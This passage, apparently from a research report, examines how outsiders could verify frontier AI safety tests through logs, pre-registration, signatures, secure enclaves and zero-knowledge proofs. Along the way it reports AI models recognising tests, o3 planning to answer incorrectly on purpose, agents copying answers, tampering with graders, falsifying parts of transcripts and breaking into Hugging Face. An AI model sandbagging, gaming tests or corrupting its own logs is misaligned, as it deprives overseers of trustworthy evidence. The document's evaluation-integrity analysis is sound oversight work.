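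Each model's score is its AUROC, roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

This measures what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answered honestly. The study's real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

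Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models tried when every prompt began with a note that it was a test of the model's behaviour. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, but had limited effects on results in other tests. Anthropic says that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users.

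By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. These results don't necessarily conflict. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and the effect may be strong for some behaviours and weak for others.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own tests. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voices such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models did. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who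 warns that developers are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, is more positive, and told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can make a misleading result easy to reproduce. An outsider who copies the test exactly also copies the cues that revealed it to the model, and may get the same reassuring score. EPA would likewise have got a passing result by repeating the laboratory test on a Volkswagen, because the car's software detected the test and lowered emissions. If the outsider makes the tasks more realistic and the model behaves worse, the difference is informative, but the developer can truthfully reply that the outsider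 ran a different test.

One promising remedy is to test models on real conversations. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and grades the result. In this set-up, Sol very rarely reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, but it did so much more often in some of OpenAI's artificial tests. However, outsiders don't have those conversations, so the more realistic test is harder for them to repeat.

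### Rerunning, regrading and testing another way

The public can't fully rerun many frontier safety tests. They would need the tested checkpoint, the secret questions, the harness and the budget, and the developer controls at least the first two. They can rerun public benchmarks on released models, but those rarely determine whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

Regrading needs much less, because the outsider only has to score the recorded outputs again, with a different grader or rule, and the model need not still exist. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 recorded tasks from four benchmarks, which took 89 hours in total. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark as an improvement, so they have some interest in finding faults. METR's three time horizons show how much a new scoring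 rule can change results without any new runs. But outsiders can regrade only when the developer publishes the outputs, which few do for tests of dangerous abilities. Regrading also can't correct for a bad harness or a model that recognised the test.

An outsider can also check a developer's conclusion by another method, without repeating the developer's test. METR did something like this when it couldn't trust its own measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, although the benchmark scores came from OpenAI.

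Writing new tasks for a released model is the check that remains most open to the public, since anyone with access to the model can do it. It works much better for disproving a safety claim than for confirming one. If an outsider gets the released model to do something the developer said it couldn't, the claim is wrong, unless the developer has made the model more capable since the test. If the outsider fails, the model may lack the ability, the safeguards may have blocked the attempt, or the outsider may not have tried hard enough.

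## What do published test logs show, and what can they hide?

Outsiders who can't rerun a safety test can still check how the developer ran and graded it if they can read the logs. A score of 0 out of 60 means only that a grader marked 60 attempts as failures. The logs may show that the model tried and failed, refused, ran out of time, or succeeded in a way the grader missed.

### The parts of a log

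Kirgis and colleagues compare the log of an AI agent (a model that plans and uses tools over many steps) to a sandwich, with the inputs and outputs on either side of a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

| Part of the log | What it contains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, system prompt, tools, limits on steps or computing | Whether the model had the tools it needed; whether the instructions conflicted or gave away the answer |
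| Execution loop | Reasoning, tool calls, results and error messages, step by step | Whether the model attempted the task, took a shortcut or did harm on the way |
| Output | The final submission and the reason the run stopped | Whether the model finished, gave up or hit a limit |
| Grading | What the grader saw, its rule and its verdict | Whether the verdict fits what happened |

Readers often need to see several parts of a log together. To judge whether a model cheated, for example, they need its full instructions as well as its actions, because an action is only cheating if the rules forbade it. The instructions can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add some.

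*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers used AI models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. One agent, taken from a benchmark's official code, had examples from the test in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after paying for the runs, and threw out the results. On a web research test, agents found the official answers online eight times. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

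Many failures also had little to do with the model. On three of the benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

### What a score leaves out

People who rely on a benchmark score usually infer an ability from the score, usefulness in practice from the ability, and safe behaviour from both. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score alone can't justify any of these inferences, and they give examples of each going wrong.

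A score can overstate ability when an agent copies the answer or tampers with the grading code, but understated ability is the bigger worry for safety tests. The UK's AISI found that it had underestimated models in a cybersecurity test because some refused outright and others quietly stopped engaging. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI systems, raised performance on another cybersecurity test by 10% only by installing missing software packages. Models may also fail on purpose. In a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing well on physics questions would be penalised, "so we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

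Even an accurate measure of ability may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a well-known coding benchmark. Two agents with the same score can also differ greatly in the harm they do. For example, a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole code branch both score zero.

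The argument is convincing within limits. A pass or fail mark doesn't show how runs with the same result differ, but the paper's examples come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often scores mislead. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that build log-analysis tools, including Transluce, whose tool Docent the paper uses.

### Thirteen models on τ-Bench Airline

For their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark by the company Sierra in which an AI agent plays an airline customer-service worker. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy.

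The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its main measure was the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass all five only 33% of the time.

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They gave two AI judges the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, and asked whether the submission deserved a pass. Then they checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

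- In nine tasks, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.
- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous, so the simulated customer might ask for something other than what the answer key expected.
- In eight, the database, the tools or the grading was faulty. One tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

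Across all 50 tasks, the models passed all five attempts 20.8% of the time on average. The average was 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which implies about 1.6% on the flawed ones.

Removing tasks that models usually fail would raise the average score on any test, and the researchers used low pass rates as one sign that a task was suspect. The doubling is therefore meaningful only if the 25 tasks really were faulty. A separate review by Amazon AGI provides fairly good evidence that they were. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25, and Kirgis and colleagues discovered it after finishing their own review.

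The logs also showed a weakness that the benchmark's usual scores had hidden. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push the agent to break the policy. An AI judge checked whether the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know about a gap that large.

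### Objections, and the trouble with AI readers

Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better tasks isn't enough when half the tasks in a benchmark are faulty, though they accept that remedy in principle. Agents solve long, open-ended tasks in ways that even careful designers don't foresee, so somebody has to look at what the agents did.

Another objection is that results are what matter, so an agent that succeeds by a shortcut has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test should predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change in the set-up. The objection is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, where the shortcut may itself be the worrying ability. In either case, the evaluator needs the log to find out whether the agent used a shortcut.

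The most serious objection is that logs can be far too long for people to read, so evaluators use AI judges, which make mistakes of their own. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examine one run in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read them, assuming three words to every four tokens.

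Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than performing the task, and that reading existing logs usually costs less than running more tests. In their own data, GPT-5, acting as a judge, caught 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers' manual check found faulty, but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same role, caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. The judges were therefore good at producing a list for people to check, but publishing their unchecked counts would have meant reporting 35 or 33 faulty tasks instead of 25.

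Several judges may make the same mistake, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between judges doesn't establish that they are right. They also point out that an analyst's choice of judge, scoring instructions or unit of analysis may change the finding. Their software, Transect, links every label to the place in the log that it describes, so that readers can check it.

The largest known check of this kind shows how hard it can be to review test logs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits and delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount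 of data when drawing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. Using Sol was awkward because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

### Who publishes logs now

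Some benchmark organisers already publish logs. Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The collection has grown to 26,597 runs, and the logs include every model call, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*. The team has stopped adding new models for now, and the leading results on the site come from models released in 2025. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the coding benchmarks SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have also begun to release logs with their scores.

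All of these mainly measure how useful agents are. For tests of dangerous abilities, frontier developers typically publish scores and a few chosen excerpts, and releasing the full logs doesn't appear to be standard practice. The OpenID Foundation, by contrast, publishes the logs behind every successful certification. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs of their internal evaluations by default, with restricted access where necessary. They say uptake has been slow because of the cost and because there is no penalty for not adopting the practice.

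### Twenty batches, one of them clean

Even a perfect log shows only what happened in its own run. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 5%, and the developer publishes complete, genuine logs of 60 attempts, all failures. Any reader can confirm the score of 0 out of 60.

As before, the chance of a clean batch of 60 is about 4.6%. If the developer runs 20 batches, the chance that at least one is clean is

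1 − (1 − 0.046)^20 ≈ 61%

Over those 20 batches the model would succeed about 60 times in 1,200 attempts, but a reader who saw only the clean batch would conclude that it probably can't do the task.

The problem gets worse if the developer can also decide afterwards where a batch begins. The chance that 1,200 consecutive attempts contain 60 failures in a row is about 96%.

A team can select favorable results without bad intentions. Evaluators run tests many times while they fix bugs in the harness, and they naturally regard the early runs as practice and the last one as the real test. If they stop fixing bugs when the result looks reassuring, the effect is much the same as deliberately choosing a batch of runs with clean results.

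The remedy is to register the test beforehand. Leading medical journals have required this of clinical trials since 2005, partly because companies were publishing favourable trials and shelving the others. An AI developer could lodge a dated plan with an outside body before the first attempt. The plan would name:

- the model version, the tasks and the harness
- the number of attempts and the rule for stopping
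- the grading rule
- the faults that would justify discarding a run

The developer would then log every run from the moment it starts, including those that crash, and publish a numbered list of all runs. MLPerf's rules already set the number of runs in advance, which shows that companies can work this way.

Registration wouldn't make 60 attempts more informative, but readers would know that the chance of a clean result was 4.6%, not 61%.

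A developer could evade the rule by running the test privately and registering it only once the result looked safe. To detect this, an outsider would need independent evidence of the earlier runs, such as computing records or an employee's account. The developer would at least have to state falsely that no other runs took place, whereas one that has made no commitment can omit 19 batches without saying anything untrue.

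### Tuning, cuts and forgeries

Accurate logs can also mislead in ways other than omitting runs. A developer might try five harnesses and publish only the logs from the one in which the model did worst. Readers could notice that a tool was missing, but they couldn't know that the model had succeeded with it. The developer might also have trained the model to refuse requests that closely resemble the test questions. The logs would then contain 60 firm refusals, but the model might still help a user who phrased the request differently.

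A log may not reliably identify the model that was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an online address without notice, so two logs with the same model name may come from different models. A log can also omit work that an agent delegates to other agents. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, helper agents generated 89% of the tokens, so a log of the main agent alone would have left out most of the run.

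The model's reasoning is the part developers guard most closely, and many give users a summary instead of the raw text. Yet intentions often appear in the reasoning before the model acts on them, as with o3's plan to answer incorrectly. If a model considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly, only the reasoning will show that it did. A summary could easily omit that passage, even if nobody meant to hide it.

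A developer could also forge a log, since nothing in an ordinary text file proves that a model produced it. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes detectable, but Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, note that a valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete or its claims true. Forgery is probably a smaller risk than omission, because several employees might have to take part in it or ignore it. A forged log would also be hard to explain as a mistake if it were discovered, whereas the company could say that 19 missing batches were debugging runs.

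The tested agents can also corrupt the test logs. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In October 2026, METR argued that companies' tools for observing AI systems are security-critical infrastructure and should be protected as such.

### Reasons to keep logs private

Publishing a log usually means publishing the test question, and often the answer. Later models may then train on this material or look up the answers during the test. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, found that search agents came across test questions and their answers on Hugging Face and often acknowledged it. The Princeton team encrypts its logs to keep them away from automated scrapers, but also publishes the script that decrypts them. The encryption should keep the logs out of most training data, though a capable agent could still find and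 decrypt them.

Some logs are dangerous to publish, such as those of a successful weapons task or a working jailbreak, but outsiders would learn the most about the risk from these logs.

Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold parts of their test logs. Competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and the details of a harness may reveal how a company gets good results. Privacy matters most when tests use real conversations, as OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations do, because people may have asked about private matters such as their health and didn't agree to have their conversations published.

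These reasons justify keeping weapons questions secret, but hardly justify hiding an invented office task that checks whether a model lies to its manager. A developer can publish the logs of tasks it has retired. It can also publish a list of runs with the date, model version and result of each, without revealing any questions or reasoning. Such a list would be enough to expose the 19 missing batches. Companies may resist publishing even this, since OpenAI had METR remove some figures on transcript length and the scale of the experiments as trade secrets.

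### Access for vetted readers

For material too sensitive to publish, Kirgis and colleagues propose removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could read transcripts that included the raw reasoning. METR took no payment apart from computing credits.

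OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. To test whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the board and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a useful way to look for omitted runs, but it requires a second record of the same events.

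METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and in return METR could state publicly whether the cuts mattered. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a similar assurance about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These assurances are valuable because readers can't judge whether a cut was important.

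The public still has to rely on METR, which depends on good relations with the companies. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Other arrangements give the developer more control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), some evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and OpenAI had the final say over which of their findings went into its system cards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public.

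Vetted readers would learn most if they could choose the logs themselves. Suppose a grader has wrongly marked successes as failures in 5% of a developer's logs. A reader who picks 60 logs at random and reads them carefully has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error, but the chance may be zero if the developer picks the 60.

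## Can signatures and cryptographic proofs make a self-run test verifiable?

A reader who picks 60 logs at random still has to trust that the developer didn't rewrite them first. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with checks anyone can run. The main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest, are digital signatures, hashes published in advance, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Signatures show who issued a record

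A developer signs a file digitally with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character of the file has changed. If a developer signs a report of 0 successes in 60 attempts, nobody else can alter the report unnoticed, and the developer can't easily deny having issued it.

A developer can sign a false report, put any date on it, or leave out unfavorable runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts as proof of which model a company ran, because the signer is the party that might be cheating.

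Signatures are more useful when they tie a claim to its evidence. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement for software written by AI agents. The statement identifies the finished code and lists the log of every agent session behind it, each with its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A safety team could adapt this format to identify a published score and list the 60 logs behind it. If someone later swapped a log, its hash would no longer match the one in the statement. The format doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, and Kainan and Hershman don't report using the system in practice.

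*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) calls for every AI system to come with a "risk manifest", a file in a standard format that other software can read and compare. If the developer signed the manifest, a customer's software could automatically check who issued it, which version it covers and whether any field is empty. The proposed minimum covers bias, energy use and the origin of the data, but not dangerous abilities. A developer could also put a false figure in a manifest as easily as in a system card.

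Wasi and colleagues expect manifests to spread through government purchasing, as lists of software components did in the United States. That route is uncertain, since the US government dropped its requirement for software security attestations within four years.

### A hash can fix the plan before the result is known

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows how to find two different files that give the same one. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret document today and prove later what the document contained.

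For the test with 0 successes in 60 attempts, this would work as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the developer writes a test plan, as in the registration scheme described earlier, and identifies the model in it by a hash of its weights (the numbers that the model learned in training). It adds a long random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the plan by hashing the guess.
2. It hashes this plan and enters the hash in a dated public register.
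3. After each attempt, including any that crash, it adds the hash of the log.
4. Later, it gives an inspector the plan, the random number and the logs. The inspector hashes each file, compares the results with the register, checks that the plan came first and recounts the successes.

If the plan counted a partial break-in as a success and the developer relaxed that rule after seeing three partial break-ins, the new plan's hash wouldn't match the registered one. If the developer instead removed the logs of those three attempts, the inspector would find 60 hashes but only 57 files. The inspector can work under a confidentiality agreement, because the public needs only the hashes to count the attempts.

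The register must be append-only, meaning that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. The usual design hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash depends on every entry. In a register of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given entry is included. Outsiders keep copies of the top hash, so they would notice if the operator changed earlier entries. Web browsers already rely on registers like this to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

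Without a shared register, a developer could publish hashes of 20 test plans in 20 obscure places and later reveal only the plan whose batch showed no problems. A register would keep the other 19 entries visible, provided the developer had to enter all 20 under its own name and account for each one.

A register can't show what happened before its first entry, so a developer could still run a clean batch of tests in private, then register its plan and submit the old logs as new. To make this harder, the plan could require each attempt to start from random numbers that an outside source publishes only after registration. The old logs would contain the wrong numbers, but the developer could replace them, and an inspector would have to rerun the model to notice. This requirement also wouldn't stop the developer from registering a weak harness.

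### Secure hardware reports what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory. The owner of the computer can switch the enclave off but can't look inside it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave can convince a stranger that it ran a particular program:

- The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
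- As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation.
- The user supplies a fresh random number that the attestation must include, which rules out an old copy. The user sends data only if every hash matches the software they expect.

A matching hash is reassuring only if somebody knows what the software does. Ideally the code is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get an identical file. The lowest layers are closed, so users have to trust the chip maker for those.

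Because the chip signs the attestation, a developer can't forge one just by controlling the computer. The developer would also need the manufacturer's help or a flaw in the hardware, and researchers have found several such flaws.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this idea for AI safety benchmarks. Their protocol has three steps:

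1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the original and the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and an auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It also publishes an attestation in a public register that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions.
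3. **Use.** A customer sends a prompt to another enclave, which refuses to load any model whose hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. They compared the prototype with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU).

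| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this ratio is for ordinary processors without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

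The parties all have to trust Amazon, which supplies the secure hardware and also runs the cloud. They could repeat the audit on several vendors' enclaves and choose which attestation to believe. This would make a result harder to fake, but it would also make a leak more likely, because one broken enclave would be enough to expose the model and the questions.

A developer that supplied both the model and the test could still run the audit 20 times and cite only the clean result, and all 20 attestations would be genuine. If an outside auditor supplies the questions, the auditor knows how often the test ran, but then the developer no longer runs the test alone.

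Releasing only one overall result protects secrets but also makes the test harder to scrutinize. Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty airline tasks by reading logs, which they couldn't have done with only an attested score. An enclave could also release hashes of its logs, so that a vetted reader could later check the originals against them.

### A 2026 pilot with a Google model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried enclave testing on one of its own models. "Double-blind" here means that the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AISI took part in a smaller trial in 2024, which used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

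The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and graded the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead, so overhead is no longer the main obstacle for a model of this size. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

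Trask and colleagues designed the pilot mainly to keep test questions out of Google's training data. It gives weaker protection against a developer that wants to fake a result:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't inspect everything that ran in the enclave. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because the build uses private signing keys.
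- Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation, so anyone who doubts Google still has to rely on it.

The paper discloses all three problems but gives no safety scores. Half of its 30 authors are affiliated with Google. The pilot shows that a large developer will put a proprietary model into an enclave with someone else's secret test, but not yet that a sceptical outsider could verify the result without trusting the developer.

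Flash Lite also ran on a single GPU, while the largest models need many machines working together. Trask and colleagues plan to link enclaves across such a cluster next.

Enclaves don't stop a developer from choosing which model to submit. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best scorer. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer could publish the variant that looked safest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a security device for AI chips as a partial remedy. The device could prove that automated tests ran at regular intervals during training, so a developer that had committed to a testing schedule would find it harder to hide an alarming checkpoint.

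### Zero-knowledge proofs replace the chip maker with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to model evaluation. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and translates the model into a large set of equations. It runs the test normally, then proves for each answer that the hashed weights produce that answer from the test question. It can publish the proofs with the answers, or add another proof that reveals only the score. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's computer or the maker of its chips.

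Early proofs took a lot of time and storage to generate. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds and a 219-gigabyte key to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, though checking a proof took under three seconds. Each token of output needs its own proof, so if each of 60 attempts produced 1,000 tokens, one machine would need about five years to generate the proofs.

Proving has since become much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits zkLLM with the first proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model and reports a proving time for a second system, zkPyTorch. The largest model with a recorded proof so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for any one token. *Sable* (2026) attributes that result to Anthropic's FlashProve system. The times below for zkLLM and FlashProve are calculated from rates in *Sable*.

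| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 150 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2 13B | 13 billion | about 0.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion | about 0.01 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove quite the same thing, so only large differences between them mean much. At FlashProve's rate, proving 60 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would take about ten minutes on one H100. Proving 60 agent runs of a million tokens each would take more than six days, and probably far longer, because FlashProve's rate is for texts of about 1,000 tokens and the work per token grows with length.

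*Beyond Training* (2026) still rates zero-knowledge proofs as needing research and development because their overhead is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. None of the four vendors it studied offers them. That rating applies to attaching a proof to every reply in a live service, and a safety test with short answers is a much smaller job. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text. A developer could accept that delay for a few thousand answers.

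Song's more serious objection is that these systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one the developer actually runs. They use whole-number arithmetic, whereas commercial services use faster, rounded arithmetic. The two can give different answers on long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely, so an honest developer might be unable to prove an answer that its real model gave.

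The proof also covers only the model's calculation. In an agent test, the model receives results from tools, and Song states that a proof cannot guarantee those results are true. A developer could feed the agent false error messages and then produce a valid proof that it gave up. An enclave that also contained the harness and the test environment would catch this, so secure hardware may be the stronger tool for agent tests.

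### A perfect proof of a poor test

None of these tools shows that the test was good. A flawless proof of 0 successes in 60 attempts is very little evidence about the danger if the tasks or the elicitation were poor. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproducibly check it, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. Cryptography can help with the first problem but not the second. A model that hides a dangerous goal during tests produces the same outputs as a model without one, so proving that the outputs are genuine doesn't show whether the model has such a goal.

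Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to claims that something very dangerous is absent. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that an ability is present, and are often adequate for narrower claims about bias or robustness. For hidden goals, they want evidence from the model's internal activity, such as results from probes that look for signs of deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

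Outside evaluators rarely get the access to weights that such probes need. An enclave could let them run the probes without taking a copy of the model. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the matter on their own.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A developer could test one model properly and then sell a different one. Song lists cheaper substitutions that customers would struggle to notice, such as a smaller or more heavily compressed model, skipped layers, a different hidden prompt or a reduced reasoning budget.

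One solution is to serve the model from an enclave, as in the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol. Microsoft's Azure already has such a service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt, and outsiders can verify the policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring secure hardware to their live services, but says there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Song adds that this approach doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

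Random challenges would take less work than protecting or proving every reply. Under South and colleagues' scheme, a customer or auditor picks a past reply, and the developer has to prove that the committed model could have produced it. If the developer used a different model for 1% of replies, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The developer mustn't know in advance which replies the customer or auditor will pick.

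Song proposes a proof for each reply that checks only a random sample of the calculation. The default setting tolerates errors in just under half of the calculation, but switching to a smaller model would make nearly all of it wrong. If at least half is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss the errors is less than 1 in 10^31. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song, an independent researcher, has tested the method mainly on small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

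*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster spot check. The developer commits to a run by hashing all its intermediate values, then reveals a few that the checker selects. Committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas proving one with zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, each check also reveals some of the model's weights.

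Requiring an exact hash match may be too strict for AI models, because compressing a model changes its hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the compressed version also scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the GPU version. An attestation can prove that one version came from the other, but not that they are equally safe.

If a developer tests a version of the model without trained refusals, that version's hash can't match the product's, even if the developer is honest. The developer would need to register both versions and prove how it made one from the other. The record of the served configuration would also have to include the filters and hidden prompts that the safety claim relies on, because the hash of the weights would still match if someone switched the filters off.

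## What legal duties and penalties stand behind a developer's statements?

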